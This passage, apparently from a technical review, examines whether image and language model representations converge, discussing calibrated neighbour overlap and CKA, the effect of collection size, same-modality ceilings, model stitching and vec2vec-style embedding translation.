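The stricter versions of both measures give a shared link less weight if its length differs between the two models, and smaller values of τ reduce that weight further. The table shows the average calibrated score at each value of τ as a share of the score with no requirement on distances.

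| τ | Weight of a link 10 per cent longer in one model | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Agreement on neighbours and agreement on trees fall at almost the same rate. So on these measures, whether distances have to match matters far more than whether the comparison is local or global. You et al. got much the same result with distances adjusted for how the data spread out around each item, and again in 143 pairings of models on videos and their captions.

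The score falls partly because a smaller τ gives the same mismatch a lower weight. The figures in the table suggest that shared links typically differ in length by very roughly 10 to 17 per cent, which is not large. Two training runs of the same model might also differ by several per cent, and would then score low at τ = 0.01.

You and colleagues therefore put more weight on the trend. As they made the requirement stricter, scores rose less with model size, and permutation tests confirmed this for image and language models, on both neighbours and trees. If larger models matched distances as well as smaller ones do, a stricter requirement would lower all scores in proportion and leave the trend unchanged. Noise could also explain some of the flattening. At small values of τ, the score depends on the few links that match almost exactly, which makes it noisier and weakens its correlation with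 model size. The flattening at moderate values of τ is therefore better evidence than the flattening at the smallest.

Local and global agreement diverged only under extreme requirements. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7 per cent of the pairs still beat chance on neighbours, compared with 40.2 per cent on trees. This gap may have little to do with scale, because a tree on 1,024 items has only 1,023 links, while the neighbour lists have 10,240 entries, so a tree has far fewer chances of a near-perfect match.

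### How much the trees add

Shi and colleagues reply that tree overlap mostly repeats the agreement on nearest neighbours, since about 88 per cent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour. That figure is mostly a result of how trees are built, because such links make up about 85 per cent of a single tree and a random sample of tree links would contain nearly the same share. Still, because these links dominate the total overlap, it reveals little about the links between separate groups of neighbours.

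Shi and colleagues measured those joining links separately, on 2,047 items and 136 pairs of models. The typical pair shared only 1.6 per cent of the links in the middle layers (about 5 links) and 3.5 per cent in the last layer (about 11), but both figures are well above the roughly 0.1 per cent expected by chance.

You et al. are right that agreement extends beyond nearest neighbours, but their evidence doesn't establish that this wider agreement grows with model size. Across the BLOOMZ language models, its rank correlation with size was −0.16 in the middle layers and 0.57 in the last layer, and the positive correlation was not significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.23). On the smaller set of 1,024 items, the last-layer correlation was 0.72, which would have counted as global convergence without that correction.

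### Whether calibration itself removes the trend

Shi and colleagues also argue that the CKA trend may have faded because of how the calibration handles layers. A model's layers differ in effective dimension, and so in their chance level for CKA. After a random re-pairing, the highest CKA tends to come from the layers with the highest effective dimension, while the highest real score may come from quite different layers. In that case, the calibration corrects the score of one pair of layers using the chance level of another.

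Suppose that, in the invented example from before, the CKA scores of 0.55 and 0.61 come from middle layers, where the threshold is only 0.20 for both language models, and the thresholds of 0.50 and 0.58 come from the last layers. Calibrating on the middle layers alone would give scores of 0.44 and 0.51, so the larger model would agree more with the image model. Calibrating the maximum over layers instead gives 0.10 and 0.07, which makes the larger model appear to agree less.

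The procedure still limits false alarms, so it remains a sound test of whether any layers agree beyond chance. Comparing calibrated scores between models is riskier, because the threshold can rise for reasons unrelated to the layers that agree. mKNN avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers.

Shi and colleagues compared 17 image models with four families of language models to test whether this happens in practice. The table shows the average rank correlation between language model size and the highest CKA over all layers.

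| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the highest chance level among the pairs of layers. One can calculate that level from each model's effective dimensions without comparing the models. In Pythia, each doubling in size raised the real score by 0.024 and the threshold by only 0.006, and the trend survived calibration. In the other three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the real score, and the trend vanished, reversed or shrank. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers beforehand, at the middle or the end of each model, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any family.

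LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA come in only three sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it still reversed, to −0.88. The reversal in that family therefore can't be entirely due to correcting one pair of layers by the chance level of another. The trend at fixed layers also depends on clipping large activations. Without clipping, it reversed in the middle layers of BLOOMZ.

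These results make a weaker CKA trend less convincing as evidence against global convergence. But they don't show that global convergence is happening, since the trend at fixed layers could still change with the clipping or the choice of layers.

Debiased CKA should help settle whether distances are converging, because it uses all the similarities and its average chance level is 0 for every pair of layers, but two papers disagree about how much calibration changes its results. With 1,024 items, re-paired scores typically lie within about 0.001 of zero, so calibration should hardly matter. Shi and colleagues found that it changed trends by at most 0.06 in every family. In the re-test by Gröger and colleagues, however, it lowered debiased CKA's correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01. Shi and colleagues measured trends within families, while Gröger and colleagues measured them across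 all pairs, but that alone doesn't explain why subtracting almost nothing had such a large effect. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither result is a safe basis for deciding whether distances are converging.

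## Choosing the sample size, the neighbourhood and the pairing

Most of the neighbour scores reported for image and language models use the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Ten items are about 1 per cent of that collection, which is a rather large neighbourhood. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues found in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that image and language models agree far less on much smaller neighbourhoods.

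### A photographed car

If one picture in a hundred shows a car, a collection of 1,024 pictures contains about ten cars. An image model and a language model will then agree on the nearest neighbours of a car photograph if both simply group cars together, even when the caption names the make.

A collection of 15 million pictures contains 150,000 cars, but only ten can count as a given car's nearest neighbours. In the image model, these may be cars photographed from the same angle, while in the language model they may be cars whose captions name the same make. Both sets are reasonable, but they share few pictures.

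Suppose the two models agree perfectly on which pictures show cars but rank the cars in unrelated orders. With k = 10, their overlap on this photograph would be close to 1 in the small collection and about 10/150,000, or 0.00007, in the large one. Raising k to 150,000, which is 1 per cent of the large collection, would bring the overlap there back close to 1. The ratio of k to the number of items n therefore determines how detailed the models' agreement must be to score highly.

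In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. Koepke and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each of the 1,024 items and its nearest neighbour, first within the 1,024 and then among a million. The average rose from 0.80 to 0.91 for pictures in the image model DINOv2, and from 0.50 to 0.76 for captions in the language model OpenLLaMA.

### From a thousand items to 15 million

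Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures as queries and looked for their neighbours in larger and larger collections, up to a million pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION, a set of captioned images from the web. They first removed duplicates, which would have made agreement too easy. These are the scores for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA:

| Items | Overlap, k = 1 | Overlap, k = 10 | Chance level, k = 10 |
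|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.0098 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |

When k was one hundredth of the number of items, the score stayed about level.

An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level, so the two models must have something in common at this scale. But in the examples that Koepke and colleagues inspected, most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates they had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. They also point out that identical representations would agree on neighbourhoods of every size, so an overlap far above chance doesn't show that two models have converged.

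Overlap fell much less between two models of the same modality. As the collection grew to a million, the overlap at k = 1 stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. The overlap between DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, which have different developers and training methods, was lower but also fairly stable. No same-modality score fell by more than half, whereas the score between image and language models fell about fiftyfold. A large collection therefore doesn't make neighbour overlap fall sharply for every pair of models.

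Koepke and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The overlap still fell when they chose the best pair of layers separately for each size, and when they used larger models or models from other families. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with machine-written descriptions averaging 478 words raised the scores but didn't stop the decline. Overlap between text and video, and between text and audio, fell in the same way in collections of up to 100,000 items.

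The collection's size also affected the trend that supports the Platonic hypothesis. Among 1,024 items, better language models agreed more with DINOv2 at k = 10. Among a million, that trend disappeared at k = 10 and returned at k = 10,000. So the original trend concerns neighbourhoods that contain about 1 per cent of the items. The "local" neighbourhoods in the Aristotelian hypothesis are similarly large, because its supporters also tested at least ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

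### The crossing law

Shi and colleagues worked out what determines how many neighbours two models share. Pick an item and find its k nearest neighbours in model A. Then choose a distance θ in model B and count two groups:

- X is the number of A's neighbours that lie farther than θ from the item in model B.
- Y is the number of other items that lie within θ of it in model B.

If R is the number of A's neighbours that are missing from B's list of k neighbours, then

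min(X, Y) ≤ R ≤ max(X, Y).

For example, let k = 3. Suppose A's neighbours P, Q and R′ lie at distances 1, 2 and 6 in model B, and three other items, S, T and U, lie at 3, 5 and 9. With θ = 4, only R′ has crossed outwards and only S has crossed inwards, so X = Y = 1. B's three nearest items are P, Q and S, so one neighbour changes.

The proof starts from the k − X + Y items that model B places within θ. If Y is at least X, there are at least k of them, so B's k nearest items all lie within θ. B's list therefore excludes all X outward crossers, and its newcomers can only come from the Y inward crossers. If Y is smaller than X, the same argument works with the roles exchanged.

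For items drawn independently, and distances that vary continuously, one can choose θ so that X and Y have the same expected value, κ. The crossing law then says that the expected number of replaced neighbours is κ, with an error of at most √(κ/2):

|E[R] − κ| ≤ √(κ/2).

The expected overlap at that item is therefore about 1 − κ/k. If k = 100 and κ = 80, it is between 0.14 and 0.26. Applying an increasing function to all the distances in either model leaves κ unchanged, because no item crosses the boundary.

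Adding items while k stays at 10 draws the boundary inwards, because the ten nearest items are now closer. Whether items cross it then depends on how well the models agree about small differences in distance. Shi and colleagues give a rough formula for this:

share of neighbours replaced ≈ (d/2) · σ(r), with r proportional to (k/n)^(1/d).

Here r is the radius of the neighbourhood, d is the number of dimensions in which the items vary, and σ(r) is the typical disagreement between the models about distances near r, divided by r. If the disagreement stays the same size while the radius halves, the share of replaced neighbours doubles, as long as that share is small. If it shrinks in proportion to the radius, the overlap stays the same, and if it shrinks faster, the overlap rises. The radius depends only on the ratio k/n, so the overlap should be stable when that ratio is fixed. Unlike the crossing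 law, this formula is an unproved heuristic.

Shi and colleagues then measured overlap on samples of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs from COCO, a standard collection. At k = 10, the median overlap across 15 pairings of an image model with a language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the sample grew. The table converts their median rates of decline into percentages.

| Models compared, k = 10 | Change each time the number of images doubles | Share of the score left after a 64-fold increase |
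|---|---|---|
| Image model and language model | −33% | 9% |
| Two image models | −14% | 42% |
| One language model trained from two random starting points | −1% | 96% |
| Chance | −50% | 2% |

At equal ratios k/n, the median scores for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by at most 4 per cent. Those for k = 1 differed by up to 19 per cent, so the ratio doesn't fully determine the score when neighbourhoods are tiny. Shi and colleagues repeated the test with sentence encoders, models trained to give whole sentences useful vectors. The scores for k = 10 and k = 100 stayed within the limit on variation that they had set in advance.

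They had also planned to use the crossing law to predict the overlap in new data, but none of their methods for estimating κ passed a preliminary check on artificial data. These failures don't cast doubt on the law, which is a theorem, but they mean that nobody has measured how much of the fall in real models comes from the change of scale. Shi and colleagues say only that the change is "at least partly" responsible.

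### What still divides the two papers

In both papers, as the collection grows, the overlap between image and language models falls steeply if the number of neighbours k is fixed, but stays nearly level if the ratio of k to the collection's size is fixed. At a fixed k, the overlap between two models of the same modality falls much less. Both papers also treat comparing ten neighbours as a finer test when the collection is larger.

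Shi and colleagues present the change of scale as an alternative to explaining the fall by the coarseness of the shared structure. The two explanations seem compatible. Image and language models fail a finer test that two language models pass, which is good evidence that image and language models share little fine structure. Exact convergence on all distances, as in the idealised derivation of Huh and colleagues, would produce agreement at every scale, which present-day models clearly lack.

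It is still unclear whether the representations are getting closer. Koepke and colleagues see no evidence of convergence in fine detail, because alignment no longer increased with better language models at k = 10 among a million items. Shi and colleagues consider convergence on distances an open question and recommend measuring the trend at several ratios of k to n. That seems right, because a small improvement would be hard to detect when few neighbours match and many of the matches are near-duplicates.

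### Why 1 is the wrong yardstick

The score between two good models of one modality, called a same-modality ceiling, shows what level of agreement is realistic between an image model and a language model. Two image models don't score a perfect 1 with each other, even though they receive identical pictures, and we can hardly expect an image model to match a language model better than it matches another image model. An overlap of 0.14 is therefore better compared with this ceiling than with 1.

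*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) measured such ceilings with ten neighbours among 1,024 items. On the Wikipedia pictures, the image model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B reached 0.143 at their best pair of layers. Two image models reached 0.538 and two language models about 0.5, so the score across modalities was a little over a quarter of either ceiling.

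On two collections with better captions, COCO and DOCCI, the best pairs of separately trained image and language models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, whose image and text halves were trained together to match pictures with captions. CLIP scored 0.32 on COCO and 0.29 on DOCCI, so a model can evidently match pictures to captions well without a neighbour overlap near 1. A newer jointly trained model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, scored 0.41 and 0.45, still below the same-modality level.

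A ceiling depends on the models compared and on the items. With one picture for each of 1,000 kinds of object, Koepke and colleagues found overlaps of 0.48 to 0.68 between image models. With twenty pictures of each kind, the overlaps rose to 0.73 to 0.82, because in every model a picture's ten nearest neighbours could all show the same kind of object. A tester should therefore report a range from several pairs of models, including pairs from different families.

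A same-modality ceiling can also be too high a standard for comparing image models with language models, because two image models receive the same information, while a caption leaves out much of the picture. To test how much the missing information matters, Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model describe the photographs in the ImageNet validation set at lengths from under 15 words to over 1,000. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models using centred kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA), both corrected for chance.

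Longer captions raised the agreement between the image model and the language models only up to 100 to 250 words. Agreement then levelled off at 83 to 92 per cent of the ceiling for image models by CKA, but at only 51 to 58 per cent by RSA. That ceiling was high, with an RSA of about 0.95 between two image models of one family and about 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3.

CKA is more favourable because high-variance directions dominate it. When Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, the top three principal components carried 80 per cent of the weight in CKA. RSA between the two models was 0.75 with only those three components and 0.55 with every component. The remaining components aren't just noise, since adding them lowered RSA between two image models, or between two language models, by at most 0.02. Herbst and colleagues found that neighbour overlap collapsed under very strong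 compression and needed roughly 100 dimensions, so three components don't capture all the shared neighbours.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. One of their results fits this less well, because it shows that the gap between modalities doesn't simply widen as the distinctions get finer. Within single ImageNet classes, where only fine distinctions remain, RSA across modalities reached 77 to 85 per cent of the ceiling, a larger share than for all the images together. Comparing only the class averages gave 0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models, or about 84 per cent.

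The levelling off after 250 words is also weaker evidence than it seems. Each language model's vector is an average over all the words in a caption, and averaging 1,000 words may blur the details that a longer caption adds. If the language models all blurred these details in the same way, they would still agree with one another.

### Several captions for one picture

The derivation of a shared kernel assumed that every event has exactly one picture and one caption. The Wikipedia test set is also paired one to one, but images and captions are not generally paired this way. In the full English Wikipedia collection, 7.1 per cent of captions belong to more than one image, and 24.6 per cent of images have more than one caption. The caption "Coat of arms" occurs 2,716 times.

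Koepke and colleagues tested what happens when the pairs are not one-to-one. They used one dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt and another with 11 generated captions for each photograph, and added the extra images or captions one at a time.

| Measure | 1 to 12 images per prompt | 1 to 11 captions per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | falls from 0.119 to 0.012 | falls from 0.110 to 0.008 |
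| CKA | stays between 0.63 and 0.66 | stays between 0.47 and 0.50 |
| RSA | stays between 0.56 and 0.59 | stays between 0.37 and 0.40 |

The fall in neighbour overlap is weak evidence that the models differ. Suppose a prompt about a red car by the sea has 12 images. The ten nearest neighbours of one of these images may well all be among the other 11. The language model has only one vector for the prompt, so that vector's ten nearest neighbours must be other prompts. The overlap would then be 0 however similar the two models were. Koepke and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the measure. Overlap declined similarly for real captions and photographs from Wikipedia, with up to five images per caption or five captions per image.

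They also tried a measure that avoids the problem. An item's neighbourhood in each model is everything within a fixed radius of it, and all images of one prompt count as a single item. The score is the number of items in both neighbourhoods divided by the number in either. It remained stable as they added images and captions.

### Whether better language models still align better

Huh and colleagues predicted that language models would align more closely with image models as they improved. Koepke and colleagues checked this with 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. To predict a model's alignment with DINOv2 from its benchmark score, they fitted a line to the 19 older models and tested it on the 36 newer ones. In the table, an R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the line predicts no better than the newer models' average, and a negative value means it predicts worse than that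 average.

| Benchmark | R², 19 older models | R², 36 newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The old trend partly continues for Wikitext and HellaSwag, which are closest to what language models learn in their initial training. It fails for the four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, where the strongest new models align no better than the best old ones. Even the partial fit depends on the analysis, since R² was negative on all six benchmarks when calibrated CKA or RSA replaced neighbour overlap. It was also negative on all six when Koepke and colleagues tested newer models that had later training, such as instruction tuning, separately from those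 that had not.

A negative R² means that the old line no longer fits, but a weaker trend could still exist. Herbst and colleagues looked for one among 21 language models. The correlation between MMLU scores and alignment with DINOv3 was 0.46 on the Wikipedia pairs and 0.66 on DOCCI, which has careful, detailed captions written by people. The correlation for ARC scores on DOCCI was 0.73, while GSM8K scores showed no significant correlation. Cutting the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length lowered the MMLU correlation only to 0.59, so noisy captions seem to hide the trend more than short ones do.

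These correlations are compatible with the levelling off that Koepke and colleagues found. The 21 models include old and weak ones such as BLOOMZ, and these can produce a correlation even if the strongest models no longer improve. Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024, so the trend they found is in coarse structure.

A model that is better at language tasks does not necessarily align better with vision models. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* describes a text encoder with 109 million parameters that aligned better with image models than language models 660 times its size did. A network's training objective can matter more for alignment than its size or capability.

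### What to report

A single overlap score is hard to interpret without the following information:

- **A curve over k and n.** With 16,384 items, k = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 cover neighbourhoods from 0.006 to 6 per cent of the collection. Repeating this on random subsets of 1,024 and 4,096 items shows whether scores at the same k/n agree. If they do, one can compare them with other studies at that ratio.
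- **A ceiling at every point of the curve.** It should come from several pairs of image models and several pairs of language models, on the same items. A ceiling measured at k = 10 among 1,024 items is no guide to k = 10 among a million.
- **A chance level.** This is k/(n − 1) for one pair of layers chosen in advance, but the best score over many layers needs calibration by re-pairing.
- **The pairing.** The tester should remove near-duplicates and state how many captions each picture has. If there are several, the tester can keep one per picture or count neighbours within a fixed radius.

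Anyone who claims that models converge as they improve should show the trend at several values of k/n, since it may hold at 1 per cent but disappear at 0.001 per cent.

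## Translating one model's representations into another's

A similarity score measures how closely two models' representations match, but it doesn't provide a way to translate between them. If the representations are isomorphic, some map turns the first model's vectors into the second's. If they are isometric, that map is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection or a shift. A tester can fit such a map on some items and check it on the rest. In the harder version of the test, the tester has a set of vectors from each model and must work out which ones correspond using only the distances within each set.

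### Stitching two networks together

Lenc and Vedaldi described an early form of translation in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another with a "stitching layer", a simple map trained so that the combined network performs its task well.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a measure of similarity:

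stitching penalty = lowest error of (later layers of A ∘ s ∘ early layers of B) − error of A,

where s can be any map from a simple class, such as linear maps. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points for image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. It was at most about 5 points when one network had learned from labelled pictures and the other from unlabelled ones. CKA gave no consistent verdict on the same networks. Stitching is more lenient because the map can discard whatever the later layers don't need. Adding 1,000 random numbers to every vector would lower CKA, but a stitch could simply ignore them.

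A stitching layer might learn the task itself. To check this, Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of an untrained network to a trained one. The combined network performed much worse than the trained one, especially when they stitched at later layers.

That control does not detect another problem. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that stitching can succeed even between networks trained on unrelated tasks. Smith and colleagues trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale, which it did with 99 per cent accuracy. When they stitched the digit network's later layers to the colour network, those layers sorted colours into ten classes with 100 per cent accuracy, although the colour network had never seen a digit. They then replaced the first network with random vectors, one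 for each class, and stitched noisy copies of these to a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. From the middle layers onwards, the classifier put at least 96 per cent of the noisy copies in the right class, compared with 76 per cent of real photographs.

Smith and colleagues cut a digit classifier in two and trained a stitch to rejoin the halves, with every label moved up by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. Both halves came from the same network, so the correct translation between them was to change nothing. But the stitch learned the shifted labels, and in the later layers the network was as accurate as before.

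A linear map can send ten well-separated clusters of digits to any ten positions, just as it can with seven independent weekday vectors. A stitch can therefore succeed whenever the early layers separate the classes, however the classes are arranged. An untrained network doesn't separate them well, which is why stitching with one failed. When Smith and colleagues widened each random cluster until the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell.

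In a milder experiment, the digit and the background colour of each image both indicated its class. A network that had learned to use only colour stitched perfectly well to one that had learned to use only shape. This experiment stayed within what Bansal and colleagues proposed, whereas one could object that the earlier stitches went beyond it, because they had to learn a task other than the one the later layers were trained for.

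One remedy is to fit the stitch directly to the second network's vectors for the same inputs, instead of training it on the task. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends this because stitches trained on the task produce vectors unlike any the later layers normally receive. Measuring similarity with such stitches can even score other layers as more similar to a given layer than that layer is to itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) objects that direct matching is too strict, since it penalises differences that the later layers ignore, and proposes also training the stitch to reproduce the later layers' activations. The better method depends on the claim being tested, because differences that later layers ignore affect whether the two representations are isometric but not whether one network can use the other's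 vectors.

### Landmarks and rotations

Another way to translate is to describe each item by its position relative to a few landmarks. Moschella and colleagues proposed this in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). The tester picks anchor items a₁, ..., aₖ that both models have processed, and replaces an item's vector E(z) by the list

r(z) = [sim(E(z), E(a₁)), ..., sim(E(z), E(aₖ))],

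where sim is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If two models agree on all angles, they give every item the same list, and no fitting is necessary.

If Monday and Wednesday are the anchors in the calendar ring of weekdays, Tuesday is one step from each, so its list is (0.62, 0.62). The anchors are two steps apart in both the calendar ring and the alphabetical ring. But in the alphabetical ring, Tuesday is three steps from Monday and one from Wednesday, so its list is (−0.90, 0.62), which is Thursday's list in the calendar ring. Translating from the alphabetical ring to the calendar ring would therefore turn Tuesday into Thursday. A tester can't detect the difference between the two structures from the anchors alone and needs further pairs to check the translation.

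In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of CLIP trained on different data. They also compared CLIP with SigLIP and FLAVA, which are designed differently but also have separate networks for pictures and text. They fitted a rotation (reflections allowed) between two models using only pictures of cats and dogs. As a demanding test, they then applied the same rotation to the text vectors, which they had not used to fit it.

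A rotation fitted only on pictures raised the average cosine between a picture's translated vector and its target from near 0 to between 0.8 and 0.9. It also sharply raised the cosine for text. Pictures from 10 to 15 breeds were enough to fit the rotation, and a rotation fitted on pets also improved the match on Caltech-101, a collection of pictures of everyday objects.

The cosines somewhat overstate the agreement. The researchers subtracted the first model's average vector before rotating and added the second model's average afterwards, using separate averages for pictures and text. All the text vectors of such a model point in broadly similar directions, so adding the right average raises the cosine by itself. This step hardly affected whether a translated vector led to the right class, so the classification results are better evidence.

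More flexible maps failed in an instructive way. Linear maps and small neural networks fitted the pictures more closely than a rotation did, but worked much worse on text. A short calculation suggests why. Let f and g give the first model's vectors for pictures and texts, and f′ and g′ the second's, with equally many dimensions. Suppose both models judge every picture and text equally similar:

f(x) · g(y) = f′(x) · g′(y).

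If a linear map A takes one model's picture vectors to the other's, so that f′(x) = A f(x), then the text vectors must follow g′(y) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹ g(y) to keep these products equal. If A doubles the length of picture vectors in some direction, the text vectors must shrink by half in that direction. A and (Aᵀ)⁻¹ are the same map only if A is a rotation or reflection. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues proved that A must be a rotation or reflection if the products agree on a sufficiently varied set of anchors, because these models give every vector a length of 1.

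This is good evidence of an approximate isometry between the representations of models trained for the same purpose. But all of these models were trained on pictures paired with captions, so the result is little evidence of how the representations of a model trained only on pictures relate to those of a model trained only on text.

### Matching by distances alone

Suppose an image model has vectors for a cat, a dog, a horse and a car, and a text model has unlabeled vectors for the corresponding words.

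| Pictures | Distance | Words | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 1 | W1, W2 | 6.2 |
| cat, horse | 3 | W1, W3 | 1.9 |
| cat, car | 7 | W1, W4 | 1.1 |
| dog, horse | 2 | W2, W3 | 4.1 |
| dog, car | 6 | W2, W4 | 7.0 |
| horse, car | 4 | W3, W4 | 3.2 |

The longest distance in each model suggests that W2 and W4 are the cat and the car, in one order or the other. The shortest is between W1 and W4, so W4 must be the cat and W1 the dog. A computer can do this systematically by trying every order π of the words and choosing the one that minimises

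Σ (Xᵢⱼ − Y_π(i)π(j))²,

where X and Y are the two tables of distances. With each pair counted once, the correct order has an error of 0.11. The next best of the 24 orders, which confuses the cat with the dog, has an error of 4.31.

A correct match found without any known pairs is stronger evidence than a similarity score. The score is computed on items the tester has already paired, and it can be well above chance even when the two sets of distances differ too much to show which item corresponds to which. Fitting a map also requires known pairs, which a flexible map can memorise. Matching without them leaves nothing to memorise, and a random matching of ten items has only a 1 in 3.6 million chance of being entirely correct.

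Failure is much harder to interpret, partly because symmetries in the domain can make translation fail even when the two models are exactly isometric. Suppose both models place north, east, south and west at the corners of a perfect square. Rotating the square by a quarter turn or flipping it leaves the distances between the points unchanged, so eight of the 24 ways to match one model's points to the other's fit perfectly. Choosing among those eight at random gets one direction in four right on average, which is no better than guessing.

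A perfect ring of weekdays has 14 such symmetries, seven rotations and seven reflections. Once we know which vector is Monday, the other days can run either forwards or backwards around the ring, and identifying a second day tells us which. Uneven spacing can also break a symmetry, but only if both models are uneven in the same way.

Finding the best order is also difficult. Ten items can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, which a computer can check, but 40 items can be ordered in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways. No known method solves every large problem of this kind efficiently, so researchers use shortcuts that may stop at an order that is better than similar orders but not the best overall.

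### Words in different languages

The first large-scale attempts to translate one model's representations into another's used word vectors. If the vectors for English and Spanish words form the same shape, one can align them and build a dictionary without any starting translations.

*On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) tested whether word embeddings in different languages are isomorphic by drawing a graph for each language, with a line from each word to its nearest neighbours. The graphs were far from isomorphic, even for closely related languages and frequent words. Some of the mismatch comes from the languages themselves, since English "the" corresponds to "der", "die" and "das" in German, so no one-to-one map exists.

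One misplaced line breaks a strict isomorphism, so the paper also measured how close two graphs are to being isomorphic. It compared their Laplacian eigenvalues, a list of numbers that can be computed for any graph and is the same for isomorphic graphs. Non-isomorphic graphs can also share the same list, so a match doesn't prove isomorphism.

*Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces* (Patra, Moniz and colleagues, 2019) estimated how close word vectors in different languages are to being isometric, and found that the match weakens as the languages become more distantly related. By allowing maps that aren't rotations and adding some known translations, its method produced better dictionaries than earlier methods on 15 of 18 language pairs.

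Differences in training text, as well as distance between the languages, may make two sets of word vectors match poorly. According to *IsoVec* (2022), matching without known translations works for closely related languages when the text is of high quality and covers the same subjects, and gets worse as the subjects diverge. *IsoVec* also added measures of isomorphism to the training objective, which made the vectors of different languages somewhat more similar in shape. A poor match may therefore come more from the training than from differences in how the two languages categorize things.

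### Sentences in different text encoders

Translating vectors for whole sentences is harder, because two collections of text usually have no sentence in common. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to translate between sentence encoders without using any text encoded by both. For each pair of encoders, they took a million passages for one and a different million for the other, all from a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. Their method, vec2vec, trains a neural network to produce vectors indistinguishable from the target encoder's own, to recover the original vector when translating there and back, and to preserve the inner products between vectors.

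The test of a translation used 8,192 new passages. A translated vector passed if it was closer to the target encoder's vector for the same passage than to its vector for any other passage. Random guessing would succeed about once in 8,192 tries.

Six of the 20 translations did not test the method, because the vectors already matched at least 99 per cent of the time without translation. These six were between GTE, E5 and Stella, three encoders that were built on the same earlier model, BERT, and had presumably inherited their coordinates from it. The match rate without translation is therefore an essential baseline. It was close to 0 between encoders built on different models.

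*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the neural network with an almost pure rotation. The method groups each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters and matches the centres by their distances, as in the four-item example. The centres then serve as anchors for relative representations, which give a rough pairing of sentences. The method computes a rotation from this pairing, then repeats both steps until the result stabilises. Dar used 60,000 sentences in total and needed under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics card.

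The table gives the range of results for translating between encoders built on different models. The baseline is optimal transport, a family of methods that match two sets of points by minimizing the total mismatch between them. It had an advantage because both of its sets came from the same texts.

| Texts to match | Method | Correct matches | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 Wikipedia passages | vec2vec | 82–100% | under 1% |
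| 8,192 Wikipedia passages | mini-vec2vec | 96–100% | not run |
| 800 tweets | vec2vec, trained on Wikipedia | 53–100% | 1% or less |
| 8,192 medical records | vec2vec, trained on Wikipedia | 1–60% | 2% or less |
| 8,192 Wikipedia passages, to or from CLIP's text encoder | vec2vec | 0–72% | under 1% |

The Wikipedia results are the best evidence that separately developed text encoders share structure well beyond nearest neighbours. Dar's method matched cluster centres, which lie far apart, and it couldn't have done so unless the encoders roughly agreed on the distances between them.

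These results don't show that the encoders are isometric. With each encoder's average vector subtracted, the average cosine between a vector translated by Dar's rotation and its target was only 0.49 to 0.71, an angle of 45 to 61 degrees. Unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so an angle of 60 degrees is enough to pick out the right passage from thousands, but much of each vector still has no counterpart in the other encoder. The drop on medical records also suggests that the encoders don't match exactly, because medical records resemble one another more than Wikipedia passages do, and telling them apart requires finer agreement. The translator had also seen little medical text, which may also explain the drop.

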